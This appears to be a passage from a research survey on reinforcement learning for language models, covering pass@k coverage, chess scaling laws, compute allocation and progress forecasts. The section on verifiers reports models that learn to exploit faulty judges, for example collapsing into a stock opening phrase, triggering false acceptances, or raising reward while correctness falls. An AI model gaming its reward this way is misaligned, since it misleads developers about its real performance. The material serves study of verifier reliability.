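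### Coverage can also grow

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite effect. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that coverage widened when reinforcement learning continued for a long time. Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in their own experiments with Qwen and Gemma models. The table shows the effect of training on mathematics, measured with 1,024 attempts per problem. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model moves colored boxes to their targets.

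| Model and test | pass@1 before (%) | pass@1 after (%) | pass@1,024 before (%) | pass@1,024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
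| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma, CodeContests | 23.3 | 21.2 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons and rose sharply on BoxNet, where the models rarely succeeded before training. Cheng and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with *ProRL*, since large gains in coverage mostly appear where coverage started low. The training data also affect coverage. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to Qwen's training, its coverage of CodeContests fell to 60.5%, although pass@1 rose to 31.6%.

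Shifting probability among solutions that a model already has can produce both outcomes. If a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, but it will almost certainly solve both within 1,024 attempts at each. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@1,024 falls to about 55%. By contrast, raising a success rate from 0.01% to 1% hardly changes pass@1 but makes a success within 1,024 attempts almost certain.

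Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for their simplified model of training, in which the set of strategies never changes. Coverage at N attempts depends mainly on problems with a success rate of around 1 in N. Coverage falls if training suppresses the strategies that work on those problems and rises if training makes those strategies more common. So a change in coverage doesn't prove that a model has gained or lost strategies.

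The two measures moved in opposite directions for Gemma on BoxNet, where it solved more problems after training but succeeded less often overall. Before training, it could solve 16 of the 100 problems. After training, it had 2,819 fewer successes on those 16 combined, but gained 1,011 successes on 14 problems it had not solved before.

### Absent from the sample or impossible?

Some of the changes in coverage depend on very few successful attempts. Qwen's coverage of AIME 2024 fell from 27 to 25 problems because, after training, it no longer solved two problems that it had previously solved only three times and once in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2025, its coverage rose from 23 to 25 because it solved two problems it had not solved before training, one of them 24 times and the other once.

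A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. Failing all 1,024 rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.29%. A solution that first appears after training may therefore have been possible before training, at a rate too low for the sample to catch. Cheng and colleagues' statistical test gave p = 0.5 for each AIME set, so chance could easily explain both shifts.

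Other changes are far too large to be due to chance. In one BoxNet problem, the model had to move a blue box to a neighboring square before delivering it. Gemma never succeeded in 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards. Qwen got worse at one programming problem, which it solved 375 times before training on mathematics and programming and never afterwards. A correct program from before training was fast because it sorted the numbers first, but every program Qwen wrote after training ran out of time.

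Even the jump from 0 to 749 doesn't show whether Gemma learned a new kind of plan. Training could have raised its success rate from 0.1% to 73% by reinforcing a plan it already produced, but rarely. The distinction hardly matters to a user, though, because nobody could have relied on a plan that appeared once in 1,000 attempts.

Counts of new methods have the same problem. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis of Qwen's solutions, 12.7% of attempts after training used a method absent from 16 attempts at the same question before training. But a method the model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 attempts. On one question about finding patterns in text, none of the 16 attempts before training used binary search, a fast way to find an item in a sorted list, and 11 did afterwards. Qwen already knew binary search, since it had used it on another question before training.

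A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, so no solution is strictly impossible. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually solve a problem. In practice, the limit is the number of attempts a training run can make. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem in each of ten passes through the training set, and its success rate stays at 0.1%, it has only a 15% chance of ever solving the problem. It can still learn to solve it if practice on easier problems raises that rate first.

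### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. According to Cheng and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that comparisons of coverage can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer. A base model that leads only because of lucky guesses loses its lead under this stricter check.

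Multiple-choice tests show the problem most clearly. Before training on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model answered every question on the science test GPQA Diamond correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it did so for 97.5% of the questions. The model probably knew no less than before but gave the same answer more consistently, even when that answer was wrong.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and manually checked the models' solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The untrained model had at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the untrained model had a valid solution for five of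 six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

These checks show that many of the untrained model's rare successes are real, but they cover too few problems to measure the difference in coverage. The programming results are better evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found that untrained models overtook trained ones on programming problems too as the number of attempts increased. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole effect, although it may explain much of it on benchmarks with short answers.

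### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining

The experiments with Qwen and Gemma start from finished pretrained models, so they can't show how the results would change with more pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both stages using chess models. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens.

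They then fine-tuned models on chess puzzles with written-out lines of play, so that the models would consider several continuations before choosing a move. The models did this reasoning in chess moves instead of words. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model scored 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. This last stage takes a lot of compute, so the main experiments used only four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each with several amounts of pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations.

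Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to all 36 runs:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

The score is pass@1 on puzzles of medium to high difficulty. C is the RL compute, and C_ref is a reference amount of 10^20 operations. L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. f(L) is the score a model reaches when its RL compute equals C_ref, and g(N, T) is the number of points it gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

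Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well. At 10^20 operations, the models' rankings by loss and by score had a correlation of 0.99. The fitted f(L) rises steeply as the loss falls. With the published constants, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the score from about 14% to 24%.

The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The correlation was 0.84, so this part of the formula is less exact. Shen and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4.

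To test the formula, they left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 points when they also had to predict the pretraining loss, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, the error rose to 4.8 points, which is the best available estimate of the formula's error for a somewhat larger model.

### How better pretraining restores returns

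Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points to a model's score. Gaining 10 more points takes about 320 times as much compute. If the developer pretrains the model on ten times as many tokens, the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute rises to about 5.7 points, and 10 more points take about 57 times as much. The model pretrained on more tokens also scores higher with the same RL compute, because its loss is lower.

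The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs were too short to level off. Shen and colleagues derive it as an approximation to the middle of Khatri and colleagues' saturating curve. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models were long enough to estimate a ceiling. Across ten of these runs, the fitted ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of the puzzles and was higher when the pretraining loss was lower. A linear function of the loss explained 90% of the variation in the ceiling.

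This is the most direct evidence that pretraining affects how much a model can improve, as well as how fast. All ten models were the same size and used the same reinforcement learning method, so they differed mainly in their amount of pretraining. The result also suggests that a company could keep its gains log-linear for longer than a single run would allow by moving to newer pretrained models. Microsoft moved to newer ones several times during its long period of improvement.

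More pretraining also takes compute and has diminishing returns, so Shen and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Extra compute helps more in pretraining when the pretrained model is weak, but reinforcement learning adds more once the pretraining loss is falling only slowly.

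Pretraining compute can keep growing even as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget. If the total budget grew a hundredfold while the share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%, reinforcement learning compute would grow 640-fold and pretraining compute about 72-fold (ignoring the small amount of compute used for fine-tuning). Shen and colleagues used their formula to find the best division at different model sizes, and the share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. The predicted score changes little near the best division, so these percentages are less certain than the upward trend.

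The best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts a user can make. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for the larger chess models. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did. Meta, by contrast, reported that pass@16 rose during Muse Spark's training.

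### Why would pretraining loss predict the result?

*The Coverage Principle* (Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation based on "coverage", the probability that a model places on good answers. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the theory, coverage determines whether later training or repeated sampling can succeed, and predicting the next token during pretraining implicitly improves it.

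A small improvement in the loss can matter a lot because the loss is the average negative log probability per token, so small differences add up over a long solution. Suppose a correct solution has 100 tokens and the model's average loss on them is 0.07. The probability of writing exactly this solution is e^(−7), or about 1 in 1,100. If more pretraining lowers the average loss to 0.05, the probability rises to e^(−5), or about 1 in 150. Reinforcement learning would then find this solution about seven times as often. The chance of finding at least one correct solution is higher, since most problems have many.

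However, the average loss on ordinary text can fall without making correct solutions to hard problems any more likely. A model might get better at predicting names and dates without getting better at mathematics. Coverage is therefore a better indicator of readiness for reinforcement learning than the loss, though it is harder to measure. In the chess experiments, loss and coverage probably improve together because all the pretraining data are chess games. Shen and colleagues' exponential formula for f(L) is consistent with this reasoning, but they chose it because it matched the data and behaved sensibly outside the measured range.

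### What chess can and can't show about language models

Chess is useful in the dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds anything new, because each position has a limited number of legal moves. Shen and colleagues could calculate how much probability a model gave to each move, averaged over 128 sampled lines of reasoning, without waiting for the model to play the rare ones.

On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model had ranked highly from the start. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability and the right move almost none. The right move was still unlikely after fine-tuning but became the most likely move during reinforcement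 learning, although a different wrong move also kept considerable probability.

Together, the two changes explain how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat. They are also evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing preferences. If it did, one rule would relate each move's new probability to its old one in every position, and Shen and colleagues found that such a rule fitted only moderately well. But the model could already make a move that had a probability of, say, 1% before this training. The chess results therefore support the idea that training can find rare solutions, but they don't show whether it can create entirely new ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which Shen and colleagues cite for the opposing view, reports that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones.

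Shen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model with about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions during pretraining. They gave each version the same fine-tuning and up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again reached higher scores, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The experiment can't separate the effects of tokens and loss, because more tokens always meant a lower loss. It also used only one model size.

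The numbers from chess are a poor guide to dividing a language model's compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world, every puzzle has exactly one accepted solution, and the largest model in the main reinforcement learning experiments has 680 million parameters. In the fitted laws, ten times as much pretraining data also removes about 79% of the part of the loss that depends on data in chess, compared with about 48% in language. A language model might therefore need a very different split, even if its best share for reinforcement learning also rises with the budget.

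## What happens when answers are hard to check?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Random mistakes by the verifier mostly slow training down, but a mistake that the model can learn to trigger can ruin it. Better checks usually require people to write reference answers, compare responses or audit the verifier. Training on easily checked tasks doesn't remove that need, because its benefits carry over unevenly to other tasks.

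### How a verifier's mistakes enter training

Group-based training makes a wrong answer more probable if the verifier accepts it, and a right answer less probable if the verifier rejects it. If the verifier for Beth's cookie problem recognizes only digits, an attempt that ends in "six" counts as a failure, and training also makes the sound reasoning that led to it less probable.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also 5% of wrong ones. How much this matters depends on how often the model solves the problem:

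| Success rate | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | Learning speed compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 10 | 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% | 81% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 83% | 40% |

For at least half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier's false acceptance rate can't be much higher than the model's success rate. Harder problems therefore need more accurate verifiers.

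The last column uses a formula from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes a simplified model of GRPO. Learning speed is proportional to J/σ, where J is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The model being trained improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative.

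The model can still learn in the bottom row, where five of every six accepted answers are wrong. The average score is about 0.06, so a right attempt gets an advantage of +0.94. The verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts, so a wrong attempt scores 0.05 on average and its average advantage is −0.01.

In this theory, random errors change only how long learning takes. But real training runs stop at some point, so a slower run ends with a lower score. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that Rad and colleagues' programming model reached 20.8 without errors. With J = 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

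The result is very different if the 5% are always the same kind of wrong attempt, such as a program that fails on a case the tests never cover. The verifier then always accepts both the flawed program and the right one, and the flawed program starts out five times as common. In Rad and colleagues' model, training eventually concentrates on whichever rewarded approach was most common at the start, which here would be the flawed one.

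*Checking the Checkers* reports that when a verifier for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the model's pass@1 fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. When a trigger for false acceptance worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

### What real verifiers get wrong

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, which is the safer mistake. On the MATH500 problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* takes these figures from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They correspond to J = 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the judge.

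Answer-checking programs recognize 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where the same answer can take many more forms. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. *Checking the Checkers* audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct, and that fixing such mistaken rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

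Software tests tend to be too permissive. For 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated search for weaknesses found a program change that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

Model judges are the easiest to exploit. Some approve a response that contains only a colon, or one that opens with a phrase such as "Thought Process:". In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became that phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

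A verifier's accuracy can also change during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that as models get stronger, answer-checking programs reject more of their correct answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Testing a verifier only before training can therefore overstate how reliable it will be later.

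### Verifiers trained on human labels

Learned verifiers predate the current reasoning models. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that their verifier benefited more from additional data than fine-tuning did. Training a verifier with only answer keys can improve results substantially. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 68.2% of GSM8K after fine-tuning on generated problems, and 81.5% when a verifier trained with GSM8K's roughly 7,000 training problems selected from its attempts.

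Marking only the final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems. A verifier trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. Giving the annotators convincing wrong solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

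Annotating individual steps is expensive, and *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of the step labels are wrong. Step-level verifiers can also fail when a model is trained against them rather than when they are only used to choose among finished attempts. In one such training run, a small model's GSM8K score fell from 71% to 31%.

For questions without a right answer, developers have long trained reward models, which learn from people's choices between two responses to predict which response people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a model trains too hard against one. They needed more labels than people could reasonably provide, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and labeled the data for smaller ones. As the model trained against a smaller reward model, its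 quality according to the gold model followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here R is the improvement in true quality, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from its starting behavior. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. For example, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, R rises to 0.74 at d = 7.4, then falls to almost zero at d = 20. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so with a better reward model, the model can train for longer before its true quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

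Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

More comparisons let the judge pick the best from a larger pool of responses, but the gains diminish because exceptional responses are rare. Similarly, the best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it.

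They tested the law with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest reward model. Log-linear growth fitted that model almost equally well, explaining 99.0%, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger reward models. Under the new law, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds about 10% less than the one before. The shape also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. As in the 2022 experiments, a large model supplied the labels, so the law still needs to be tested with human preferences.

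### Can models learn from wrong answers?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Qwen mathematics model gained up to 24 points on MATH500 after training on answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong, which was within 5 points of the gain from correct ones. The paper suggested that the training had brought out reasoning habits learned in pretraining. If this were true in general, the accuracy of verifiers would hardly matter.

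In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the "wrong" answers and found that at least 16.4% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had missed other correct answers because of their format. After removing these, they trained the same model again, and it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 than when trained on correct answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that much of Qwen's improvement comes from learning to present an answer. With random numbers as the answer key, the model ended up worse than before training.

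The gains also depend on the model. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong answers, most models did nearly as well as with the original answers. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving even when 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training scores barely changed as the share of wrong answers grew, so it was apparently memorizing the answers it was given, whether or not they were correct.

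Zhu and Kang found no harmless error rate. Wrong answers in 10% of the data lowered scores by about 1.5 points, and the loss grew steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. This is compatible with Rahman and colleagues' results if performing "nearly as well" can include a loss of a point or two. Cai and colleagues proposed correcting each update for the verifier's estimated error rates and reported results close to those of noise-free training. Zhu and Kang tried one version of this correction, using the true error rates, and saw no consistent benefit. The correction assumes that errors are random, whereas real errors depend on the question.

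In their most practical experiment, they examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found human errors in 372. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Training on the corrected set instead of the original raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points in five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. For a developer with a small, flawed dataset, correcting it carefully may help more than any change to the training method.

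Training without any answer key is riskier. Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. This method helped only Qwen's specialized mathematics models. Another model improved at first, but after about 500 steps it collapsed into giving the same output every time. Rewarding a model for its own confidence led to collapse in every case.

Extra mathematics pretraining and fine-tuning on 43,500 examples of worked reasoning let a Llama model learn from small problem sets. The same training also let it learn from majority votes and from a problem set in which 70% of the answers were wrong. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning helped much less. Good examples before reinforcement learning can therefore partly make up for a poor verifier, but a person or a stronger model has to write them.

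### Rubrics and model judges

In medicine or writing, a single answer key rarely makes sense. Experts can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade responses. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the response tells the patient to call an ambulance. Rubrics take a lot of writing. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten each.

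A rubric divides a vague judgment into questions that a judge can answer more reliably, and it gives partial credit. But the rubric can be wrong or incomplete. A response could meet every criterion and still recommend a dangerous drug if no criterion covers it, and even a perfect judge would accept that response.

A better judge model can replace some human work. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training with a 4-billion-parameter judge leveled off at a reward of 0.70, while training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.87. The same study found that the distribution of errors also matters. Reversing the verdicts for up to 15% of whole groups of attempts lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points.

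Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. One analysis cited in *Checking the Checkers* estimated that the votes of nine leading models are equivalent to about two independent votes. Larger judges also aren't reliably harder to fool with empty phrases.

Developers can't count on the training curve to reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The paper proposes auditing some answers and using the results to correct the training updates. In its experiments, partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. The audits need a more reliable judge than the verifier, which for difficult professional work often means an expert.

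### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

If practice on mathematics also made a model better at medicine and writing, developers would need fewer checks in those fields. Two studies from 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning at least transfers better than supervised fine-tuning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while fine-tuned models often lost some. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues used tasks such as a card game in which players combine four cards to make 24. When they changed the value of the face cards after training, models trained by reinforcement learning still did better than before training, while fine-tuned models did worse.

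Cheng and colleagues got more mixed results with their Qwen and Gemma models. All the training described below used math problems, and the fine-tuning examples came from a larger Qwen model.

| Test | Qwen before (%) | Qwen fine-tuned (%) | Qwen after RL (%) | Gemma before (%) | Gemma fine-tuned (%) | Gemma after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
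| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 29.4 | 3.9 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 6.2 | 25.6 |

Reinforcement learning improved Gemma on only 4 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, compared with 8 for Qwen. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score on all 14. Reinforcement learning was therefore safer than fine-tuning, but it produced little general improvement.

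The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, which taught Qwen far more mathematics than reinforcement learning did and also raised its science score more. On two of the other tests, both fine-tuned models scored zero, more likely because their answers were in an unreadable format than because they had lost knowledge. Cheng and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while fine-tuning strengthens only the ones in the examples. Either method can hurt performance on a task that needs a different strategy.

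Nearly all of these tests also have answers that a program can score, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to check. The safety test is closer to such work, because a trained model judges whether the response refuses a harmful request. Both models did worse on this test after reinforcement learning.

There is little evidence from industry, but Kantrowitz's interview with Scale AI also suggests that skills don't transfer freely between tasks. Chetan Rane said that AI developers' models were diverging more than they had been a year earlier, as some companies concentrated on programming and others on business tasks. If skills transferred freely, the choice of practice tasks would make less difference to the models.

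### When annotation becomes the limit again

In school mathematics, a developer can reuse the same short reference answers for grading and increase RL compute for a long time before needing more human work. When answers are hard to check, extra compute helps only until the model starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. The developer then needs better labels, better criteria or more audits.

Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the KL divergence a model can safely use grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When a judge picks the best of N responses, the KL divergence also grows logarithmically, at about ln(N) − 1. Using ten times as many candidate responses therefore requires roughly ten times as many comparisons, and each tenfold increase improves the results slightly less than the last. Nobody has established the same relationship for full reinforcement learning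 with human labels. If it is similar, a company that increases its RL compute a hundredfold in a field like medicine would also need to spend more on expert judgment to get the same returns as in mathematics.

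## When do these curves imply that progress will slow?

On a log-linear curve, progress slows when compute grows more slowly. Most of the forecasts below place that change between 2026 and 2029, after reinforcement learning takes up so much of total training budgets that its compute can no longer grow faster than they do. By December 2026, overall AI progress had not slowed on either of two common measures. But these measures can't show whether the returns to reinforcement learning have fallen, because developers don't publish how much compute they use for it.

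### From growth in compute to yearly gains

Suppose a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute. Then

yearly gain = b × log₁₀(yearly growth in compute)

The tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 took four months. At that pace, compute grows 1,000-fold in a year and the score rises by 3b points. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute grows about fourfold a year, which adds 0.6b points. The last column uses b = 15, roughly the slope Ord read from OpenAI's charts for the AIME competition.

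| Growth in compute | Growth per year | Yearly gain | Points per year if b = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months | 1,000 times | 3b | 45 |
| Tenfold every year | 10 times | b | 15 |
| Fourfold every year | 4 times | 0.6b | 9 |
| 1.5-fold every year | 1.5 times | 0.18b | 2.6 |

Progress becomes five times slower when compute growth falls from tenfold every four months to fourfold every year, because multiplying compute by about 1,000 then takes five years instead of one. The slope b is the same in every row, so progress would slow even if reinforcement learning worked as well as ever. Near the ceiling of a saturating curve, b would shrink too.

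### How task lengths can double while returns diminish

A well-known chart of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows exponential growth. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has been doubling every few months, which seems hard to reconcile with diminishing returns.

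Compute has grown exponentially, so a score that is logarithmic in compute has risen in a roughly straight line over time. A steadily rising score can mean that the length of the tasks a model can complete grows exponentially. This can happen when a task consists of many steps, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the whole task.

| Steps the model gets right | Length of task it completes half the time |
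|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.75% | 277 steps |
| 99.875% | 554 steps |

The gain in accuracy halves from each row to the next, while the length of the task doubles. Someone who tested only single steps would think that progress was dying out. (Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual relation is looser.)

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, allows a similar conversion. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, or grows about sevenfold in a year.

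If progress on the index became five times slower, the horizon would double every 21 months, or grow about 1.5-fold a year, which would still be exponential growth. The shape of METR's curve is therefore weak evidence about whether returns are diminishing. A slowdown would appear as a longer doubling time.

### When reinforcement learning runs out of room

RL compute could grow tenfold every few months because it started so small. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that amount to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI, which quoted him in its 2025 analysis of reasoning models, expected RL compute to reach the limits of total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then to grow about fourfold a year.

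A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures gives about the same date. The largest training runs took more than 10^26 operations, about 170 times the estimated RL compute of DeepSeek's R1. If RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year and total compute grows fourfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year and closes in 11 months. A 1,000-fold gap would close in 15 months.

Epoch AI said only that progress "may" slow after that. Better data and algorithms, it said, might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less. A shortage of good problems, or the cost of the trial runs before the main one, could also end the rapid growth early.

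Ord makes a similar argument in terms of cost. The table shows how total training compute changes when a developer increases RL compute tenfold and leaves pretraining unchanged.

| RL compute as a multiple of pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 times |

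Ord estimated that by October 2025, developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. They can't repeat that, because another increase of that size would also greatly increase the total.

Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning would need about 1,000,000 times as much compute to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. In two earlier estimates, the equivalent increase in inference compute was about 1,000 times. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so six rather than three. He calculates that an increase this large, starting from Grok 4, would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size.

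The million-fold figure depends on a slope that Epoch AI disputes. If scaling RL compute were as effective as scaling inference compute, a 1,000-fold increase would be enough. Even that would take five years if RL compute grew fourfold a year, so Ord's main point holds under assumptions much more favorable than his.

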